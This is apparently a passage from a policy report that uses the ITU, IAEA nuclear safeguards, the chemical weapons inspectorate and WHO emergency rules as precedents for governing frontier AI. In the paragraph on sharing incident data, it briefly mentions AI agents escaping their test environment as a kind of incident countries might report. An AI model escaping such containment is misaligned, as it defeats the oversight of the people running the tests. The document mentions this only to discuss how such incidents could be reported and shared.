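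Governments also face different incentives when they restrain frontier developers than when they coordinate on radio. Suppose two governments can each make their developers delay a model for safety tests. If both require the tests, each gets a benefit of 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, because the other's companies pull ahead. Each government does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both required them than if neither did. An agreement to require tests therefore needs verification and some penalty for cheating, which the ITU cannot provide.

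The conclusion depends on these figures, which are also invented. If an untested model is likely to harm its own country first, a government has reason to require tests even if its rival doesn't. Evidence that convinced governments of this could do more for cooperation than a new treaty. Radio engineers could convince governments more easily because interference was immediate and anyone with a receiver could hear it.

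The closest match to weather data is information about AI incidents, which Schüür wants the UN to help countries detect and share. A warning about a new kind of attack, or about agents escaping their test environment, could help every country that runs similar systems. But incident reports are usually more sensitive than weather data, because they can drive away a company's customers or reveal a weakness to an enemy. Governments would therefore need to agree on what stays confidential before they could expect developers to report much.

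## What can nuclear inspectors find, and what happens when they find it?

Unlike the ITU, the IAEA can send its own inspectors into a country to check whether the government has told the truth. They have caught several governments breaking nuclear rules. But the IAEA has almost no power to punish violations, and the results have varied widely, from the dismantling of Iraq's weapons programme to North Korea building a nuclear arsenal.

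### The bargain behind the inspections

Much of the equipment used to make fuel for power stations can also help to make a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors, and the same centrifuges can raise it to the level weapon designers prefer, about 90 per cent. Reactors also turn some of their fuel into plutonium, the other bomb material, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel.

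President Eisenhower proposed a bargain at the UN in December 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would share it, and an international agency would check that the recipients used it peacefully. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but in its early years it mostly inspected individual reactors and fuel that a supplier had sold on that condition.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, widened the bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. All other countries in the treaty promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament. The five do not have to accept inspections, though each voluntarily lets the IAEA into some civil sites. India, Israel and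 Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have built nuclear weapons.

The bargain is unequal, but most governments had practical reasons to accept it. The main exporters of reactors and fuel generally refuse to sell to a country without safeguards on all its nuclear material. As in aviation, governments accept oversight partly to gain access to a market.

### From declaration to conclusion

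Safeguards start with a declaration in which the government gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and a list of its nuclear material. The government then reports every later change.

Inspectors check the list much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 600 kg, so it should have 900 kg left. If the operator measures only 898 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error and residue in the pipes could explain it.

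Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record whether anyone has moved one. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, the IAEA loses what it calls continuity of knowledge, and inspectors may have to measure everything again. At the end of the year, the IAEA states whether it found any sign that the government had diverted declared material from peaceful use.

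In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the mid-2020s the safeguards department had roughly 900 staff and contractors and a regular budget of about €160 million a year, which is small for work on that scale.

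### A target in kilograms and months

The IAEA can plan its inspections because it has defined how much material matters and how quickly it must detect a loss. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The detection deadlines roughly follow the time a government would need to turn each material into bomb components.

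| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates, for example, that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Iran also had 6,024 kg enriched up to 5 per cent. That is almost fourteen times as much uranium, but at 5 per cent it contains only about four significant quantities, because each is 75 kg of uranium-235 at that enrichment. Inspectors also have a year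 to notice a loss of this material, rather than a month.

The thresholds are conventions, and critics have long argued that they are too generous. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and a modern designer could manage with less. Measurement error also limits what inspectors can detect. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone that one bomb's worth was missing, so the IAEA also has to rely on cameras, seals and on-site inspectors.

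Even so, everyone involved knows what the inspectors are looking for, how much of it is significant and when a check is overdue. AI has no agreed unit for inspectors to count, though some researchers hope chips or training runs could serve as one.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, inspectors counted the nuclear material that governments declared and seldom looked for anything else. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploited this. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found its declared material in order, while thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings there and at other sites.

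The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base. In September, a team found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. Inspectors later learned that Iraq had also planned to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb from it, which it might have had time to do because inspectors came only every six months.

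The IAEA's board, 35 governments that supervise the agency, responded by reaffirming the right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. It also asked governments to submit the design of a new facility when they decided to build it. Previously, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The biggest change was the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up microscopic traces of uranium.

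The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and adoption has been slow. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material, but only 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The number rose to 138 a year later, and Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. More than 40 states still had only the comprehensive agreement almost thirty years after the reform.

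These legal differences affect what the IAEA can conclude. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2025, which implies that it had found no sign of a secret programme. It was still evaluating the other 63 states that have an Additional Protocol. For most of the rest, it can vouch only for material the government declared, as it did for Iraq before 1991. A few countries with little nuclear material still have an outdated agreement that gives the IAEA too little information to draw any conclusion.

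Inspectors with strong powers can also show that a suspicion is wrong, as they did after returning to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. This did not stop the United States, which had already decided on war, from invading less than two weeks later. Its own experts then searched the country and reached the same conclusion as the inspectors.

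### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and that the amount was about 90 grams. Plutonium changes predictably as it ages, and the inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated some on several occasions. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like hidden waste stores.

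The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, the highest authority available. The agency had caught a false declaration and reported it there less than a year after the first inspections.

The Council's resolution that May called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, still abstained. Direct talks with the United States achieved more. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

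The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. It imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea has now tested six weapons, and outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea, "if and when requested", among the agency's priorities.

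### Iran from the June 2025 finding to the present

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, raised the first public alarm about Iran by revealing a secret enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors then spent years piecing together what Iran had left out of its declarations. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. This time the five permanent members agreed, and the Council passed six resolutions by 2010, four of them imposing sanctions. An agreement in 2015 limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors unusually wide access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since.

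On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again, mainly because it had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. The board did not refer the matter to the Security Council that day. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments behind the finding wanted to give Iran time to change course.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Before the attacks they had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but they have verified none of it since. The IAEA believed more than 200 kg remained at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, but it does not know how much survived in total.

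In July 2025 Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. After that, the IAEA got into only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Grossi said that an interim peace accord in June gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*), and they did not get in.

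The board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

In November, Grossi could report inspections only at Bushehr for the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The highly enriched uranium should be checked every month, so the IAEA has missed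 about 17 checks in a row.

Iran argues that it cannot let inspectors in while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, and it has complained that information about its programme might leak. The IAEA replies that a government cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA has the better legal case, since a right to stop inspections in a crisis would make them useless when they matter most. But Iran's complaint points to a real problem, because inspectors need to know where the sensitive material is, and a government that expects an attack has a reason to hide it. The strikes also ended the inspectors' knowledge of Iran's most dangerous material, whatever damage they did to its centrifuges.

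### Who decides on penalties

A majority on the IAEA's board can outvote a great power because no member has a formal veto, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a proposal that has majority support. Eight days after Russia and China lost the board's vote on Iran, they vetoed a Security Council proposal to keep the expert panel that monitored sanctions on Iran. The proposal had received 11 of 15 votes (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

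Those sanctions returned only because diplomats had designed the 2015 nuclear agreement to get around the veto. Under the agreement, the Council suspended its earlier sanctions on Iran, but any participant could start a 30-day process to restore them. The sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China say that this had no legal force, and the process could not make them enforce sanctions they opposed.

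The board's main referrals since the Cold War have had very different results.

| Country and date of referral | Response of the Security Council | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Had already ordered disarmament | Inspectors dismantled it |
| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | No sanctions until the 2006 test | North Korea built weapons |
| Libya, 2004 | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Libya gave it up after talks with Britain and the United States |
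| Iran, 2006 | Four rounds of sanctions by 2010 | The 2015 agreement limited it for several years |
| Syria, 2011 | None | Israel had bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |
| Iran, 2026 | No new penalty by late November | Inspectors cannot verify its current state |

The Security Council acted against Iraq, and against Iran after 2006, when its permanent members were willing. It did little about North Korea in 1993, even though inspectors had strong evidence, so the quality of the evidence does not explain when the Council acts. The IAEA's questions about Syria stayed open until the government changed. Syria's new leaders agreed on practical steps to resolve them only in August 2026, according to *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026).

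The IAEA has penalties of its own, but they are too minor to deter a government that badly wants a bomb. The board can cut technical aid or ask for the return of material the agency supplied. On the board's recommendation, the full membership can also suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds majority.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

On paper, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger inspection power than the IAEA. The OPCW's treaty, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every member, including the great powers. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site, at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

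No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the other side had cleaned up in time. It could also expect a challenge in return. The IAEA's special inspections have a similar history. The agency carried out one in Romania in 1992, at the government's invitation, and North Korea refused the one it demanded there. The threat of a challenge may deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and the effect is probably weak because no government has used the procedure in almost thirty years.

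The OPCW's routine work has achieved far more. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. But Syria kept undeclared weapons after joining in 2013 and used them. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the Security Council, and the heaviest penalty the OPCW's members imposed was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

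### Did inspections slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that governments with little interest in the bomb were more willing to join.

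Inspections probably helped, even when they were weak. A government that wants a bomb and knows inspectors are counting its declared material has to build a second, secret supply, which costs more and takes longer. Iraq spent about a decade and a great deal of money on its secret programme without producing a bomb. South Africa dismantled the six weapons it had built, then used IAEA inspectors to convince other governments that it had done so.

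The sceptical reading is that great powers did most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy's prediction that many countries would get the bomb was a warning, not a careful forecast, and many that could have built one relied on American protection instead. The United States stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes largely by putting private pressure on the two allies, which depended on it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and used their influence to get them to join.

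The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Great powers need a source that other governments will believe to tell them who is cheating, and inspectors provide one. But a government that inspectors catch can keep cheating unless great powers put pressure on it. The sceptics are right about the cases that reached the Security Council, where agreement among the permanent members mattered more than anything the inspectors did. Their case is weaker for the many countries that never tried to cheat, because nobody knows how many would have tried without inspections.

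The sceptical reading is more worrying for AI. Nuclear inspectors mainly visit countries without the bomb, and the five recognised nuclear powers could all see an advantage in that. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to start with companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto any penalty against itself. The closest precedent is the destruction of the American and Russian chemical weapons stockpiles, which OPCW inspectors observed, but both governments had agreed to that after deciding they could do without the weapons.

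## How did the World Health Organization gain and lose authority in emergencies?

Nuclear inspectors enter a country under a treaty its government has signed, but the WHO has no comparable right to investigate an epidemic. Until 2003, its rules did not even let it announce an epidemic that the government concerned had not reported. That year it acted without clear authority and succeeded, and its members then legalized most of what it had done. It has faced three harder tests since, and each weakened its standing among governments without removing any of its legal powers.

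### Working around the old rules

European governments held their first conference on epidemics in 1851, to discuss cholera, plague and yellow fever. The International Health Regulations, binding rules that the WHO's members adopted in 1969, still covered only those three diseases in the 1990s. A government had to report any cases, and other governments were supposed to keep their restrictions on its trade and travellers within set limits.

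Neither side kept the bargain. A country that reported cholera could expect its neighbours to ban its food and turn away its citizens, even when the rules didn't allow it. David Heymann, who ran the WHO's work on infectious diseases in 2003, recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some governments therefore kept quiet to protect their economies. The WHO could act only on official reports, so it could not respond when a government didn't report an outbreak. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, by the legal scholar David Fidler (2005), identifies one exception, in 1970, when the director-general announced a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported and admitted that the rules did not support him.

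The WHO's World Health Assembly asked for new rules in 1995, and the target date slipped from 1998 to 2004. One draft included compulsory arbitration for disputes over excessive restrictions, but this was quickly dropped. Another proposal, to report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, failed in field trials.

In 1997, without clear legal authority, WHO staff set up a network to collect reports of outbreaks from laboratories, charities, news media and the internet, and to check them with governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 they identified and investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries, including outbreaks of diseases outside the Regulations, such as meningitis. Some WHO officials argued that the Regulations covered this work, but Fidler thinks they were wrong in law. Governments still had a reason to tolerate it, because rumours of epidemics now travelled by email and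 a country facing a false one needed somebody credible to deny it. The Assembly endorsed the work in 2001.

### SARS and the travel warnings

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and Chinese officials disclosed little about it. The chronology in the WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) starts in late February 2003, when staff at a hospital in Hanoi fell ill. Within two weeks the WHO knew of similar outbreaks in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, and investigators later traced all of them to one Hong Kong hotel.

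The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong, Beijing, Toronto and several Chinese provinces. Such advice could cost a city much of its tourist trade within days. According to *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (Fidler, 2003), neither the Regulations nor the WHO's constitution expressly allowed such alerts. Canada protested against the warning about Toronto but did not challenge the WHO's right to issue warnings. Other governments went along with the warnings.

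In May, while the outbreak was still going on, the Assembly passed a resolution asking the director-general to take account of unofficial reports, to alert the world to serious threats after informing the government concerned, and to work with national authorities on investigations. Newspapers called this a major expansion of the WHO's power, but Fidler was more sceptical, because Assembly resolutions do not bind members and most of this one endorsed existing practice. Members also weakened the secretariat's draft, which would have let the WHO carry out on-the-spot studies after merely "informing" a government. The final text requires collaboration, so a government can still keep the investigators out.

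The outbreak ended in July 2003, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. It ended partly because people with SARS mostly became infectious once they were visibly ill, so hospitals could stop the spread by isolating them. But governments had seen the WHO act early and the epidemic end. They had worked on the new Regulations for almost eight years before SARS, and finished them about two years afterwards, in May 2005.

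### What governments must report, and what a declaration does

The 2005 Regulations came into force in June 2007 and cover nearly every country. Instead of listing three diseases, they give governments a test to apply, which the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the Assembly requested, sets out. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They then have 24 hours to notify the WHO if it meets at least two of four criteria:

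- it has a serious impact on public health
- it is unusual or unexpected
- it carries a significant risk of international spread
- it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions

An unexplained pneumonia that is killing hospital staff is both serious and unusual, so the government must report it to the WHO even if nobody abroad has caught it. The WHO can also collect unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. If the government refuses the WHO's help, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

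The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of outside experts advises on the decision and the affected country presents its views, but neither can block it. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it. A declaration lets the WHO recommend measures such as screening, quarantine or limits on travel, but governments do not have to follow the recommendations. They may also impose stricter measures if they have scientific grounds and explain them to the WHO.

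Governments that breach the Regulations face no penalty, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both governments agree. Lall notes that the committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza response called the lack of enforceable sanctions the Regulations' "most important structural shortcoming". Reporting an outbreak can also hurt a country more than concealing it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa.

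Governments also promised to build laboratories and surveillance systems. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* gives the deadline for full compliance as June 2012, five years after the Regulations came into force. By 2014, only 64 governments said they had met the requirements. In *The Lancet* in March 2020, Nirmal Kandel and colleagues counted 104 of 182 countries (57 per cent) as ready to handle an outbreak of a new disease.

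Both figures rely on governments' own reports. The WHO has offered outside evaluations since 2016, but they are voluntary, as ICAO's were before 1999. Even independent ratings were a poor guide to how countries would fare. An index published in 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both had high death rates from COVID-19. But Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) estimated that the median delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The internet could explain that drop just as well as the Regulations could.

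### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The first emergency under the new rules was a strain of H1N1 influenza, which Mexico and the United States reported promptly. The WHO declared an emergency in April 2009 and a pandemic in June. Rich countries bought large stocks of vaccine and left much of it unused, because the virus was mild for most people. Later estimates of the death toll range from about 150,000 to 575,000, roughly what seasonal influenza causes in a year.

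Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. Some suspected that vaccine makers had influenced it, since it had kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret and several of its advisers had worked for the industry. In 2011, the review committee found no evidence of commercial influence but criticised the WHO's confusing communication. It warned that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic and made 15 recommendations, including a $100 million reserve fund and an emergency workforce. According to Lall, the WHO's governing bodies seriously considered few of the recommendations.

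In 2014 the WHO made the opposite mistake and responded too slowly to Ebola. Guinea confirmed an outbreak in March, and by June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that it was out of control. The WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when about 1,000 people had died. Lall reports that many observers blamed the WHO's deference to West African governments that had tried to play down the outbreak. But the WHO's members had also left it ill equipped. Its emergency unit had shrunk from 94 staff to 34 in five years as its regular budget fell, and the reserve fund did not exist.

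That September the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a separate UN mission to run the response, a clear sign that he had lost confidence in the WHO. Nearly a quarter of WHO members imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended, according to a 2015 review led by Barbara Stocking. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO's failure led members to approve a contingency fund and a new emergencies programme, resources that earlier reviewers had been unable to get for it.

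### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned from three sources of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The Independent Panel found that Taiwan's disease control agency had emailed the WHO, an outbreak website had posted a translated news story, and the WHO's office in China had noticed a public bulletin from the city. The 2005 reform was meant for this situation, since none of these sources depended on the Chinese government notifying the WHO. The WHO formally asked China to verify the reports on 3 January and alerted every government on 5 January.

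Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, the WHO depended on China's cooperation. Its first mission to Wuhan arrived on 20 January 2020, the day Chinese experts said on television that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 other countries. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also thought the WHO should have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission before anyone had proved it. But it put some of the blame on the International Health Regulations, whose confidentiality and verification steps "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

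The eight-day delay probably mattered less than how little most governments did next. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments took concerted action only after 11 March, when the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning under the Regulations. The WHO had formally declared an emergency six weeks earlier, but governments had found it easier to wait and see.

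Governments were much quicker to ignore the WHO's advice against travel restrictions. In *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, Eaton and Humphreys (2020) describe how a senior health official in Oman passed on this advice at a meeting on 3 February, then learned half an hour after leaving that his government would suspend flights to and from China. By late April, every tourist destination in the world had travel restrictions, according to the UN's tourism agency. The governments may have been right. Lall notes that two official reviews later concluded the WHO should have recommended stricter travel measures early on.

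The search for the virus's origin went even worse. A WHO-led team visited Wuhan in early 2021, and Tedros said afterwards that the team had struggled to get raw data. China then rejected a second phase that would have included audits of the city's laboratories. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group leaned towards an animal source but could not exclude a laboratory accident. China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or the details the group wanted on animals in the markets and on laboratory safety, and the WHO could only ask for them again.

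### Why SARS helped the WHO and COVID-19 hurt it

China also concealed information in 2003, but by mid-March doctors in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto were treating SARS patients and sharing what they learned. The WHO could therefore criticise Beijing and still get information about the epidemic, which other governments needed. Its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, criticised China publicly. In January 2020 nearly all the patients were in one Chinese city. Tedros praised China's openness while his own staff, in recordings the Associated Press later obtained, complained that it was withholding data. Praising China may have been a sensible way to keep access, but it made the WHO look subservient once the virus had spread.

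An agency is thus likely to gain authority in an emergency if it has information that governments need and its early action works, and to lose authority if it gets that information mainly from the state it ought to criticise. The other two cases fit this pattern less well. In 2009 the WHO had good information and acted early, but lost credibility because the danger proved smaller than it had feared. In 2014 it could have relied on Médecins Sans Frontières but still deferred to governments, so independent sources help only if officials are willing to use them. The different outcomes in 2003 and 2020 may also reflect China's far greater power in 2020 and the fact that COVID-19, which people can spread before they feel ill, was much harder to contain than SARS.

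If a UN body learned of AI incidents only from the developers, or from governments that want those developers to win, it would start in roughly the same position as the WHO before 1997.

### What members granted and refused after COVID-19

Governments opened two negotiations during the pandemic, one to amend the Regulations and one to write a new treaty (Berman and Sharma, 2024). Progress was slow, and in the Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024), its co-chairs, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, warned that reform at this pace would not prevent another pandemic as destructive as COVID-19.

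Members proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations and adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. These came into force in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them and has since left the WHO. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. The World Health Assembly's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines this as an emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely between and within countries, or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also meet further tests, such as overwhelming health systems. Governments can still ignore the recommendations that follow a declaration.

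The amendments also created an implementation committee of member states, which first met on 31 August 2026. *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026) quotes draft terms of reference that base the committee's work on "collaboration and peer-learning". That may help a health ministry that lacks staff or money, but it will do little about a government that hides an outbreak.

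| Power for the WHO | Members' decision |
|---|---|
| Act on unofficial reports | Granted, 2005 |
| Declare an emergency despite the affected country's objections | Granted, 2005 |
| Declare a pandemic emergency | Granted, 2024 |
| Send investigators without the government's permission | Refused, 2003 |
| Take disputes to compulsory arbitration | Refused during the revision that ended in 2005 |
| Make its recommendations binding | Refused, 2024 |
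| Penalise a government that breaks the rules | Never granted |

Member states have let the WHO raise the alarm more freely but have refused it any power to act inside their borders or overrule them.

The Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, follows the same pattern. The WHO calls it legally binding, but it doesn't bind any country yet because governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The annex is meant to settle an old grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would share samples and genetic data quickly. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines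 and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, May 2026. In September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and even what "pathogens with pandemic potential" means (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

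Governments widely support cooperation in general terms. Only three countries voted against a UN General Assembly declaration on pandemics in October (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). Agreeing on the annex is harder because it would commit governments and companies to hand over things of value. Even if the World Health Assembly adopts it on time, 60 governments must ratify the agreement before it comes into force, and the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has stayed out of the talks since early 2025.

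## What happens when a great power refuses, threatens or leaves?

The United States cannot legally block the Pandemic Agreement, but the agreement will supply fewer vaccines if American manufacturers stay outside it. Great powers have this kind of practical veto in most UN agencies, but some ways of using it work better than others. The United States got international postal rates changed within a year by threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union. But it is about to leave UNESCO for the third time, partly over a 2011 decision that UNESCO has never reversed.

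### A carbon price for shipping

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed unanimously to bring this to net zero by around 2050, and in April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework to achieve it. According to IMO (2025), the framework was the first scheme to combine mandatory emission limits with a carbon price across a whole industry, and would apply to large ocean-going ships, which emit 85 per cent of the sector's carbon dioxide.

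The framework gives each ship two targets for cutting its emissions per unit of energy used. The lower target is a cut of 4 per cent in 2028, rising to 30 per cent in 2035, and the upper target rises from 17 to 43 per cent over the same period (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). Owners pay $380 for each tonne by which a ship misses the lower target, and $100 for each tonne between the two targets.

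Suppose a ship has made no emissions cuts and emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028. It misses the lower target by 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000, and the 1,300 tonnes between the two targets cost another $130,000. The total of $282,000 averages about $28 per tonne, because the other 83 per cent of the ship's emissions are free. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the scheme to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, for a fund that would reward cleaner fuels and help poorer countries.

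The US delegation left the talks midway through the week, calling carbon pricing "blatantly unfair". Saudi Arabia then demanded a vote, and its side lost 63 to 16. Pacific island states, which had wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions, abstained.

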